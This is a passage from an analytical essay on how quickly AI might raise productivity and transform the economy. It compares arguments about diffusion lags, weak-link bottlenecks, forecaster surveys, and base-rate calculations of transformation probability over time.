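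New GDP figures soon weakened Brynjolfsson's case. He had relied on a projection that the economy was growing at an annual rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter, but the figures published on 20 February put the rate at 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown. *The Economist* then estimated productivity growth for 2025 at about 1.9%, using total hours worked. That is slightly below the long-run average of around 2%, but above the 1.4% productivity growth he used for comparison.

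The remaining acceleration has several possible causes besides AI. *The Economist* suggested that tighter immigration policy had removed workers from less productive industries such as farming and construction, which would raise average productivity without making any worker more productive. It also cited research from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that found underlying productivity gains close to zero after excluding the effect of the investment boom.

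The survey of time savings gives a rough upper limit on AI's contribution to productivity growth in 2025, if its answers are accurate. The share of work hours saved rose from 1.4% in the fourth quarter of 2024 to 2.0% a year later. Only the increase can add to growth, because the first 1.4% was already reflected in output. So even if workers had turned every extra minute saved into equally valuable output, AI would have added about 0.6 percentage points, well short of the 1.3-point acceleration that Brynjolfsson's figures imply. *The Economist* used a similar method to estimate 0.25 to 0.5 points, and thought even that was almost certainly too generous.

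Brynjolfsson could reply that the survey misses much of the benefit to the heaviest users. He describes a small group of firms and workers who use AI to automate whole processes and finish in hours what used to take weeks. The survey's highest answer is more than four hours saved in a week, so someone who saved five hours and someone who saved thirty would give the same answer. If 1% of workers each saved 20 more hours a week than the survey recorded, total savings would be about half a percentage point higher. This could matter a good deal, but nobody seems to have shown that such users are common enough to affect national figures.

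The timing of the recent rise in American productivity growth is a stronger argument against attributing it to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) agree that productivity growth has risen, but conclude that most of the increase began before generative AI spread and probably has other causes. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026, when most firms still used AI lightly or not at all, and judged its effect on national productivity to be small so far. They still think large and lasting gains are likely.

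## Will AI spread faster than earlier technologies did?

AI has reached individual users faster than computers did, but it is much less clear that firms will reorganise around it faster. Some people expect a long lag because of safety rules, slow institutions and tasks that AI can't do. Others argue that the lag will be short because a capable enough system would fit into existing jobs or carry out much of the reorganisation itself. Experts in a March 2026 survey leaned towards a long lag, expecting American economic growth of only around 4% a year even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030.

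### Speed limits outside the technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for a long lag in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and expect profound effects, but over decades. They distinguish four stages: AI methods, products, early adoption and final adaptation. In Narayanan's software example, the stages are language models, AI code editors, simple apps that individuals create, and software tailored to each person. They argue that faster progress at the first stage does little to speed up the last, because each stage has different limits.

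Safety is one of the limits on how fast AI spreads in high-stakes work. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a critical 2025 reply to the essay, quotes its evidence at length. Narayanan and Kapoor had examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, partly because complex models are hard to test for every situation in which they might be used. A sepsis detection tool from the health software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could not safely run early versions on every road.

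Organisations also limit how fast AI spreads. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks have become obvious. They also find that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation and other outside constraints remain the bottleneck. In law, competition may absorb the gains. The 2023 Gradient essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* quotes a lawyer who expects AI to cover the thousand most likely edge cases in the first draft of a contract, after which the parties will argue over it for weeks.

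Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly even if AI keeps improving rapidly. They therefore tell readers not to treat a disappointing model as support for their view, or a breakthrough as evidence against it. This is consistent, but it means only evidence about how people use AI can test their claim. They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

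### Hanson's argument from precedent

The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion from history, arguing on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2025 that AI is a general-purpose technology and that such technologies spread slowly. One reader objected that no earlier invention had been a cheap substitute for human brains. Hanson answered that people had promised the same thing in each past boom of excitement about automation. Another reader was impressed by how quickly AI had improved in everyday use, and Hanson replied that what matters is how fast people use it to change big parts of the economy. He said he would bet that unemployment and AI's economic impact would not go far outside their usual ranges by the end of the decade.

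Precedent is persuasive only if AI belongs in the same reference class as electricity and computers. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that it does not, because earlier technologies helped people think and act, while AI can do both itself. This objection mainly concerns the eventual size of the change. On speed, the blogger concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor "might be completely right about diffusion" and are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

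### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones gives a reason for delay that would apply even if every firm adopted AI tomorrow. Production consists of many interdependent tasks, so the tasks AI can't do limit the gains from the tasks it can. His example is that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert.

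Suppose each unit of output takes 100 hours of work and nobody can skip a task or replace it with more of another. AI takes over some tasks completely, at no cost, and the workers who did them move to the remaining tasks. Output is then 100 divided by the hours of human work each unit still needs. The last two columns show growth over the following year if AI takes over one or five more of the original 100 hours in that year.

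| Original work that AI does | Human hours per unit | Output compared with the start | Growth at 1 hour a year | Growth at 5 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 50 | 2 | 2.0% | 11% |
| 80% | 20 | 5 | 5.3% | 33% |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 11% | 100% |

Automating half of the work only doubles output. The Gradient gives a similar example, in which AI makes writing a hundred times faster but leaves construction unchanged, and the economy only doubles in size. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, so Jones thinks growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links.

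However, the same arithmetic can produce very fast growth. If AI automates five more hours of work each year, growth passes 30% after 16 years, but at one hour a year it takes 96 years. How long weak links delay the large gains depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks.

To estimate that pace, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) examines past automation in important sectors of the American economy. The draft finds that machines' productivity within individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than workers'. Most of the gains from automation therefore come from moving tasks to machines, which improve faster. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, attributes about half of past economic growth to automation.

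Jones and Tonetti's projections from the model range widely. In one, cited by Coey (2026) in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, and objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks and underestimates how general AI will be. If AI is much more general than earlier machines, the historical pace of automation is a poor guide to its future pace.

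Jones has helped to show how much the pace matters. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company, modeled an economy in which tasks are hard to substitute for one another. They set the elasticity of substitution at 0.5, so a 10% fall in a task's relative price makes people use only about 5% more of it. They varied how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it for those tasks, how much it helps, and how often it replaces workers instead of assisting them.

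| Scenario | American GDP in 2030, compared with a path without AI |
|---|---|
| Modest change | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial change | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme change | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI, and the median answers produced a result close to the substantial scenario when entered into the model. The extreme scenario is useful mainly for showing that weak links are compatible with very fast growth, provided that AI becomes capable and spreads through the economy within about four years.

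### The case for a short lag

AI reaches its users through computers, phones and networks they already have. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, and think this instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they warn against confusing access with use. According to *AI as Normal Technology*, ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in about two months, then apparently took another year to reach 200 million.

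The AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and become superhuman within a few years, thinks this access matters much more. In its view, Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, but the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool in the 2010s had to negotiate a contract, connect the tool to its computer systems and train its doctors, whereas a doctor can simply ask a chatbot for a second opinion. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

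Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey with a very different result. More than half of doctors used AI, but often for routine tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The 76% and 12% figures are so far apart that they must come from different questions or samples, so neither is a good guide to how far AI has changed medicine.

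The AI Futures Project also argues that a few groups matter far more than the average firm. In its scenario, these are the AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies know the technology well and face little regulation, so they can use a new model for their own research almost at once. The project accepts that factories will be harder, because they need robots and rebuilt production lines. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that some effects can bypass slow institutions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they write that an attacker does not need to wait for organisations to adopt AI before causing harm. Such fast effects could be very important without raising productivity.

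#### Automation that speeds up automation

AI might also help firms install it. An AI system can write software that connects it to a firm's records, prepare training material and suggest how to reorganize work, whereas electric motors could not redesign a factory. If AI does help in this way, complementary investment, which took decades for electricity, could get cheaper as AI improves.

The researcher Tom Davidson developed a similar idea in a 2023 model of AI progress. In the model, AI systems first automate part of the research that improves AI. This speeds up the research and leads to better systems, which can automate more of it. Early profits attract further investment. In a 2026 model by Davidson and three co-authors, advances in one field of research also help other fields. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, explains that growth in that model can accelerate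 without limit despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks quickly enough.

Davidson's models deal mainly with research and growth, so applying them to adoption takes an extra step. Suppose a firm has ten departments, and adapting each to AI would take 100 days of skilled work. If every completed department makes the next one 10% quicker, the whole job takes about 651 days instead of 1,000. But if half of the work consists of negotiations and approvals that AI cannot shorten, and the rest speeds up at the same rate as before, the job takes about 826 days and the saving is half as large.

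*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, asks how slow automation would have to be to prevent explosive growth. In its simulations, full automation eventually makes the world economy 100 times larger. Spread evenly, that increase means growth of about 31% a year over 17 years, almost 10% over 50 years, or nearly 5% over a century. Erdil and Besiroglu think slow automation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because that would require a large gap between the computing power and data AI needs to begin speeding up growth and the amounts it needs for full automation. Their argument is strong if AI can eventually do everything, but it applies much less to a system that can do most office work and cannot build a house.

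#### Patel's missing-capability argument

In December 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that much of the apparent lag exists because AI still lacks abilities firms need, such as learning on the job as a new employee does, and not because diffusion is slow. If an AI system could do what a person can do at a computer, he expects employers would adopt it very quickly, because it could read all of a company's documents within minutes and employers could copy a system that had already proved itself instead of hiring someone whose work they don't know.

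On this view, ChatGPT's release in 2022 marked the technical arrival of an assistant, but a replacement worker has not yet arrived. The years since 2022 would then provide almost no evidence of how long such a worker would take to spread.

Infante's *When Will AI Transform the Economy* explains how steady technical progress could lead to modest gains followed by sudden replacement. He imagines a company that translates books of 5,000 sentences. A human translator needs 300 hours at $60 an hour, or $18,000. Alternatively, a person can check a machine translation in 100 hours and then spend additional time redoing the wrong sentences. The company can also publish the machine translation unchecked, but each wrong sentence costs it $50 in lost future business. These assumptions give the following costs per book.

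| Sentences the machine gets right | Machine with a human checker | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $15,000 | $125,000 |
| 90% | $7,800 | $25,000 |
| 97% | $6,540 | $7,500 |
| 99% | $6,180 | $2,500 |

As accuracy rises from 50% to 97%, costs fall steadily, but the company still needs a person for every book. At about 97.4%, publishing without checking becomes cheaper, and the human work on each book drops from more than 100 hours to none. An observer who saw the company at 97% might conclude that it was slow to adapt, even though it was making the cheapest choice.

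The switching point depends heavily on the cost of a mistake, and Infante admits that his figure of $50 per mistake is arbitrary. At $500, the machine would have to get about 99.8% of sentences right. Real jobs also mix tasks of very different difficulty, which would make the change more gradual. Infante expects an AI revolution to take perhaps 15 years, but would not be shocked by 10 or 30.

### Does the delay lie in the technology or its users?

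The best evidence that users cause some of the delay comes from AI models that work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI added them to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day, according to AI as Normal Technology. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which selects the model automatically, in August 2025, so a better product quickly overcame what had looked like a stubborn habit.

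Evidence from software development is mixed too. Programmers are skilled users who face few legal barriers, yet AI has raised their coding activity much more than the number of products they release. Patel could attribute this gap to AI still being unable to do the rest of the job, such as deciding what to build, while Narayanan and Kapoor could argue that the rest of the job depends on other people and cannot go much faster.

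*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date is 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The report says the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, for both. The 69-year gap therefore probably shows that people give later dates for whole occupations than for tasks, and it should not count as a forecast of slow diffusion.

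Patel's argument is hard to test because anyone can explain low adoption after the fact by naming another missing ability. A fair test would set the standard in advance. For example, employers could judge finished work without knowing whether a person or an AI system had produced it. Researchers could then record how long firms took to buy any system that passed and cost less than a person doing the same work.

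### Can AI supply its own complementary investment?

AI systems already do much of one kind of complementary work, writing software. In 2026 oliviahelens reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had written about 90% of its own code. If AI can build its own tools, it can probably also build many of the connections a customer's systems need.

However, software is only part of the investment. OpenAI employs "Forward Deployed Engineers" to help customers put its models to use. In one project, they have worked with the tractor maker John Deere and directly with farmers on personalised advice about spraying pesticides. Even a leading AI company still sends people to do this, which suggests that its models could not yet do it alone. It may also mean that customers prefer to deal with a person when they change how they work.

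In 2025, one of Hanson's readers predicted that AI would spread faster than earlier general-purpose technologies because it could do much of the adaptation and reorganisation itself. Someone, apparently Hanson, replied that AI systems were not "remotely up to the task" and would not be any time soon. AI has improved a great deal since then, particularly at long programming tasks, so the claim needs a new test. Success at programming would not be enough, because most of the complementary investment that computers needed was in people's time, training and new ways of working.

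### Can new firms bypass old ones?

Owners of working steam factories had good reason to keep them, but anyone building a new factory chose electricity. Similarly, a new company designed around AI would have no old software, job descriptions or departments to replace. If such companies undercut existing ones, the economy could change even if most established firms never learned to use AI well.

Waymo's driverless taxi business became possible only when the technology no longer needed a human at the wheel. Infante dates the company's first demonstration drives to about 2010, and it took around 15 years to remove the safety driver. Some jobs may remain even after automation. A reader of his essay pointed out that at Cruise, a competitor, each remote worker was monitoring 15 to 20 cars in 2023.

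There is little evidence that new firms are changing whole industries, and the employment records Esposito and Zhang studied show no clear sign of it. But a company run largely by AI would hire few people, so the change could be absent from such records. Sales would be a better measure, especially the share of an industry's revenue that goes to young firms with very few employees.

New firms would also face many of the same legal barriers as old ones. The Gradient names housing, energy, transport and healthcare as sectors where regulation and physical work slow change, and puts their combined share of the American economy at over a third. Even without such barriers, a group of new firms that started with 1% of a market and doubled its share every two years would need more than 11 years to reach half.

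The table lists observations that would be hard to reconcile with each view.

| Disagreement | Evidence against a long lag | Evidence against a short lag |
|---|---|---|
| Technology or users | Firms replace many workers within two or three years of a system passing a fair test | Firms make little use of such a system for a decade, although it is cheaper and legal |
| Complementary investment | AI systems redesign and run departments with little help from consultants or engineers | Each new installation takes as much human work as the last, even as models improve |
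| New firms | Young companies with few staff take a large share of several major industries | Such companies stay small, or succeed only in software |

### What forecasters expected in 2026

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) gathered predictions from academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with very accurate records, and the general public. The authors include researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions.

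Karger and colleagues asked respondents what they expected overall and what would happen if AI capabilities advanced at a slow, moderate or rapid pace by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents, completes years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI matches people on cost and reliability. Respondents were told that the scenarios describe what AI can do, and that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay its use.

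The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and US economic growth of 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically predicted 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Economists on average gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, but most predicted growth close to past trends. Their reasons included historical base rates, adoption lags, an ageing population and possible shortages of infrastructure.

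If AI advances rapidly, the experts expected growth to rise to around 4% a year, with economists slightly lower at 3.5%. They predicted that the share of adults in the labour force would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with about half of that decline, or some 10 million lost jobs, due to AI. Over 20 years, 4% growth would make the economy about a third bigger than 2.5% growth would. It is still far below the 15% that Korinek and colleagues calculated for a scenario in which AI does less than half of today's cognitive work.

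Adoption lags alone do not easily explain such moderate forecasts. By 2050 firms would have had 20 years to adopt systems that could already do most jobs in 2030. Economists who expect growth of 3.5% even then probably also think weak links, regulation or a shortage of other resources will limit AI's eventual effect. They are much less sure of their forecast for the rapid scenario than of their overall one, and their answers for it vary widely.

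Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement about the long-run economy came more from different views about the effects of highly capable AI than from different expectations of AI progress. Two forecasters could therefore agree on what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still differ greatly about growth in 2050. Disagreement was larger within each group than between groups.

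## How does counting the lag change a base rate for AI?

Counting the lag hardly changes the chance that AI will ever transform an economy, but it greatly reduces the chance that AI will do so soon. In the invented set of 40 technologies, 34% eventually succeed. If AI had the same prospects and the same long lags, its chance of transforming an economy within ten years of its arrival would be 1.7%. If the lags were a quarter as long, the chance would be 17%.

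The lag also determines how much forecasters can learn from the fact that AI has not yet transformed the economy. Four years after ChatGPT's release, that fact is evidence mainly against forecasts of very fast change.

### Three parts of a forecast

A forecast that AI will transform the economy by a given year combines three judgements:

- when a sufficiently capable system arrives;
- whether that system ever transforms an economy;
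- how long the transformation takes after arrival.

To combine them, a forecaster takes each possible arrival year in turn and adds up the results:

chance of transformation by year T = sum over all arrival years s of A(s) × p × G(T − s)

- A(s) is the chance that the system arrives in year s;
- p is the eventual rate;
- G(T − s) is the share of eventually transformative technologies that have had their effect T − s years after arrival.

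Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that a system able to do most cognitive work arrives in 2030 and a 30% chance that it arrives in 2040. The table applies two lag distributions to this forecast. The long one, taken from the invented set, reaches 5% by age 10, 50% by age 40 and 90% by age 80, with straight lines between those points. The short one reaches the same shares in a quarter of the time.

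| Arrival | Chance of arrival | Years left until 2050 | G with long lags | G with short lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 40% | 20 | 20% | 90% |
| 2040 | 30% | 10 | 5% | 50% |
| 2050 or later, or never | 30% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With long lags, the chance of a transformed economy by 2050 is 0.34 × (0.40 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.05), or about 3%. With short lags, it is about 17%. If the system were certain to arrive in 2030, the long-lag chance would rise only to 7%, so in this example the lag matters more than the arrival date.

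A base rate of heralded technologies can be used to estimate p and, if the historian has recorded dates, G. It can't be used to estimate A(s), because every technology on the list had already reached buyers. Forecasts of AI capabilities help estimate A(s), but not p or G.

The formula also assumes that p and G are the same for any system that arrives, which is unlikely. A system that could do most cognitive work would be more likely to transform the economy than a chatbot, so a forecaster who sets a demanding standard for arrival should also use an eventual rate above 34%.

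### What missing productivity gains prove

Economists have found only small effects of AI on national productivity so far. The next table starts from a 34% chance that AI eventually transforms the economy and shows how much that chance should fall as time passes without a transformation.

| Years after arrival | Long lags: chance of transformation by then | Long lags: eventual chance if none yet | Short lags: chance of transformation by then | Short lags: eventual chance if none yet |
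|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7% | 34% | 5% | 31% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 33% | 17% | 20% |
| 20 | 7% | 29% | 31% | 5% |

Ten years without a transformation are almost no evidence against a later one if lags are long, but they remove two fifths of the original chance if lags are short. After such a decade, someone who expects AI to spread quickly should therefore lower their estimate of that chance more than someone who expects it to spread slowly.

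The same evidence can help us choose between the lags. Suppose that three forecasts seemed equally credible when ChatGPT came out: the two above, and a third that gave a 90% chance of transformation within ten years, spread evenly over the decade. Four years without transformation lower the weight on the third forecast from 33% to 25%. Ten would lower it to 5%, leaving 51% on the long-lag forecast and 43% on the short-lag one. Even a full decade would do little to distinguish these two, because both gave a high chance of no transformation in that time.

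As time passes without success, the chance of eventual success falls, but the chance of success in the near future can rise. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) describe this pattern for searches that may fail in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a letter is in a desk, and it is equally likely to be in any of the eight drawers. After four drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%.

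With long lags, AI would have a 1.7% chance of transforming an economy in its first decade. If that doesn't happen, the chance rises to about 5% in the second decade. With short lags, the chance stays at roughly 16 to 17% in both decades.

These calculations use only a yes or no for each year. They leave out the spread of AI to nearly half of American workers, which is some reason to think AI has better prospects than an average technology of the same age.

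### Where to start the clock

The next table compares three starting points for AI, assuming no transformation by late 2026. The last row assumes that a system able to do most cognitive work arrives in 2030, and keeps the eventual rate at 34% to isolate the effect of the date.

| Arrival date | Chance by 2032, long lags | Chance by 2032, short lags | Eventual chance, long lags | Eventual chance, short lags |
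|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, AlexNet | 3% | 11% | 31% | 15% |
| 2022, ChatGPT | 1% | 13% | 34% | 31% |
| 2030, future system | 0.3% | 1.4% | 34% | 34% |

If lags are long, the start date barely affects the eventual chance of economic transformation. If they are short, moving the start from 2022 to 2012 halves that chance, because most technologies that were going to succeed would have done so within 14 years.

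The year 2022 best fits the definition of technical arrival for AI. A forecaster may still prefer 2012, the year of a research breakthrough, but would then need to date the other technologies from their breakthroughs too. For computers, the productivity surge of 1995 came 24 years after the microprocessor and 14 years after the IBM personal computer. Comparing the 14 years since AI's breakthrough with the 14 years between the computer's mass-market product and the surge would wrongly make AI look overdue.

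Starting the lag with a future system makes sense to anyone who agrees with Dwarkesh Patel that today's AI lacks abilities firms need. But forecasters could then postpone the start date indefinitely by dismissing every disappointing system as not yet the real thing. To prevent this, they can fix the test for arrival in advance and list today's generative AI as a separate technology, which may itself succeed or fail.

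### One entry or several

People have had high hopes for AI before. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note two earlier waves of interest, in the 1950s and the 1980s, each followed by a slump known as an AI winter. The second wave centred on expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists.

If AI is a single technology that first went on sale as expert systems in about 1980, it is 46 years old, and its chance of eventually transforming the economy is only 18%, assuming long lags. If expert systems were a separate technology that failed, adding them to the historical list lowers the share of technologies that eventually transform the economy from 34% to 33%, so generative AI's chance barely falls. The second treatment seems more reasonable, because today's language models learn from data and use little from the hand-written rules of expert systems.

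Splitting AI further can mislead in the other direction. Suppose a forecaster lists chatbots, programming agents, robots and automated research as four technologies, each with a 34% chance of transforming an economy. If they were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be 81%. But they share chips, methods, investors and customers. If they all succeeded or failed together, the chance would still be 34%.

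The best safeguard is to divide AI the same way as the past cases. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reproduce a list of five technological transformations since 1770 and match them with eight general-purpose technologies. Electricity and the internal combustion engine belong to the same transformation, as do the computer and the internet. There are therefore five or eight past successes, depending on whether we count transformations or technologies, and a forecaster who counts transformations should probably treat all of modern AI as one entry.

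### How high to set the threshold

The 34% depends on eight of the 40 hypothetical technologies having met the threshold for transformation. If the threshold were economic growth of 30% a year, none of them would have met it, just as no real technology has, and the age-corrected base rate would be zero.

None of the 40 technologies on the list has succeeded so far. With the long lag distribution, an eventual success rate of 12% would still leave a 5% chance of that result, so the list is not enough to confidently rule out rates up to about 12%. The limit is higher if more extreme changes take longer, because the technologies would have had less time relative to their lags. A forecaster interested in 30% growth has to rely mostly on evidence other than the base rate.

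### What published forecasts predict

Many well-known AI forecasts cover only the first part, technical arrival. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when widely sold products use it, and when it measurably affects society. They point out that a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

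Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors are an example of an arrival forecast. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), he used almost no information about how AI works to estimate when AGI would arrive. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The definition doesn't require any sales or economic growth.

Davidson began with Laplace's rule of succession. If something has failed to happen in n attempts, the rule gives a chance of 1 ÷ (n + 2) that it will happen in the next. AI research began in 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI, and the chance of AGI in the next year was 1 in 66. This implied a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thought that was too high, since the same rule would have given researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year.

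He replaced the 50% with a lower first-year chance, f. In his preferred version, the chance after n failed years is:

chance in the next year = 1 ÷ (1/f + n)

He chose f by comparing AGI with cases such as ambitious technologies that a scientific field was seriously trying to build, and famous mathematical conjectures. Such a conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. If f is 1 in 300, then 64 years of failure lower the annual chance only to 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%. Failure is weak evidence against later success if nobody had reason to expect success quickly, and the same is true of missing productivity gains.

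The start date made little difference here. Moving it to 2000 raised the estimate from 4.2% to 4.8%, and moving it to 1650 lowered it to 2.3%. The definition of an attempt mattered more. Epoch AI, a research institute, explains in a guide to the method that an attempt need not be a calendar year. Counting attempts by the growth in research effort gave 8%, and counting them by the growth in computing power gave 15%, because Davidson expected both to grow quickly before 2036. His overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

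That 8% covers only the arrival of AGI by 2036. The chance of a transformed economy by then also depends on whether AGI would transform the economy and how long that would take. Even if AGI were certain to transform the economy eventually, a system that arrived in 2033 would have only three years to do it.

A forecast of "transformative" AI may not be a forecast about the economy. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effects. His 2021 *Forecasting transformative AI* focused on systems able to automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He gave this more than a 10% chance by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. He expected enormous consequences, but discussed economic growth above 30% a year as a separate question.

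The 2026 survey by Karger and colleagues covers all three parts, though it combines the last two. On average, economists gave a 14% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. Their median forecast for growth in the late 2040s under that scenario was 3.5% a year, with a typical range of 1% to 7%.

The economists surveyed also thought such systems would spread slowly. In the rapid scenario, they expected generative AI to assist 24% of American work hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. To explain why growth would be modest, they most often cited slow and uneven diffusion, and they pointed to electrification, cars and personal computers as precedents.

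Whether these economists predicted a transformation depends on the threshold. In the rapid scenario, they expected labour productivity to grow 3.2% a year in 2030, up from 1.9% in 2025. If that lasted five years, it would meet the standard of one extra percentage point of growth, which computers met after 1995. By that standard, they expected a capable system to transform the economy almost at once. They did not expect it to meet the standard of 30% growth even by 2050.

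### AI that automates research

A list of motors, barcodes and computers may be a poor guide to AI that can do research, because none of those technologies could design its own successor. This is the most serious objection to using the base rate, and it is partly right.

Karnofsky argues that people who expect steady growth are looking at too short a period. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about two centuries, but over recorded history growth has mostly accelerated. He cites one extrapolation of that longer trend that implies explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, but warns against relying on it heavily. He also accepts that the recent record is a reason to doubt very early dates, including 2036.

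Changing the reference class from technologies to revolutions in growth leaves very few cases. Davidson similarly assumed that history contained two developments as transformative as AGI, and used them to set an upper limit of 1 in 130 on the first-year chance. He gave the result limited weight because there were few comparable cases, and possibly none.

Experts also disagree about how much automated research would speed up AI itself. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI forecasting experts put the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024 at 20%. Superforecasters, generalists with very accurate records, put it at 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. One bottleneck is that researchers can take a long time to find out whether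 a new algorithm improves a model. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on progress beyond human-level AI, treats the effect of such frictions as an open research question and does not settle whether the resulting changes would take months or decades.

Automated research would mainly make better systems arrive sooner. It would also shorten the lag after arrival where firms are waiting for a missing ability or invention, but much less where they are waiting for permits, construction or clinical trials. So even if the objection to the reference class is correct, some lag would remain.

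A forecaster who is unsure about the objection can assign it a probability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI falls outside the reference class and that, if it does, it has a 50% chance of transforming the economy within ten years of arrival and a 90% chance of doing so eventually. Otherwise, the long lags and the 34% apply.

| | Base rate alone | With 20% weight on the objection |
|---|---|---|
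| Chance within ten years of arrival | 1.7% | 11% |
| Eventual chance | 34% | 45% |

Giving the objection a 20% weight raises the chance of an eventual transformation by about a third, but it raises the chance of one within ten years more than sixfold. Short-horizon forecasts therefore depend much more on this weight than on the historical count. Ten years without a transformation would reduce the weight to about 11%.
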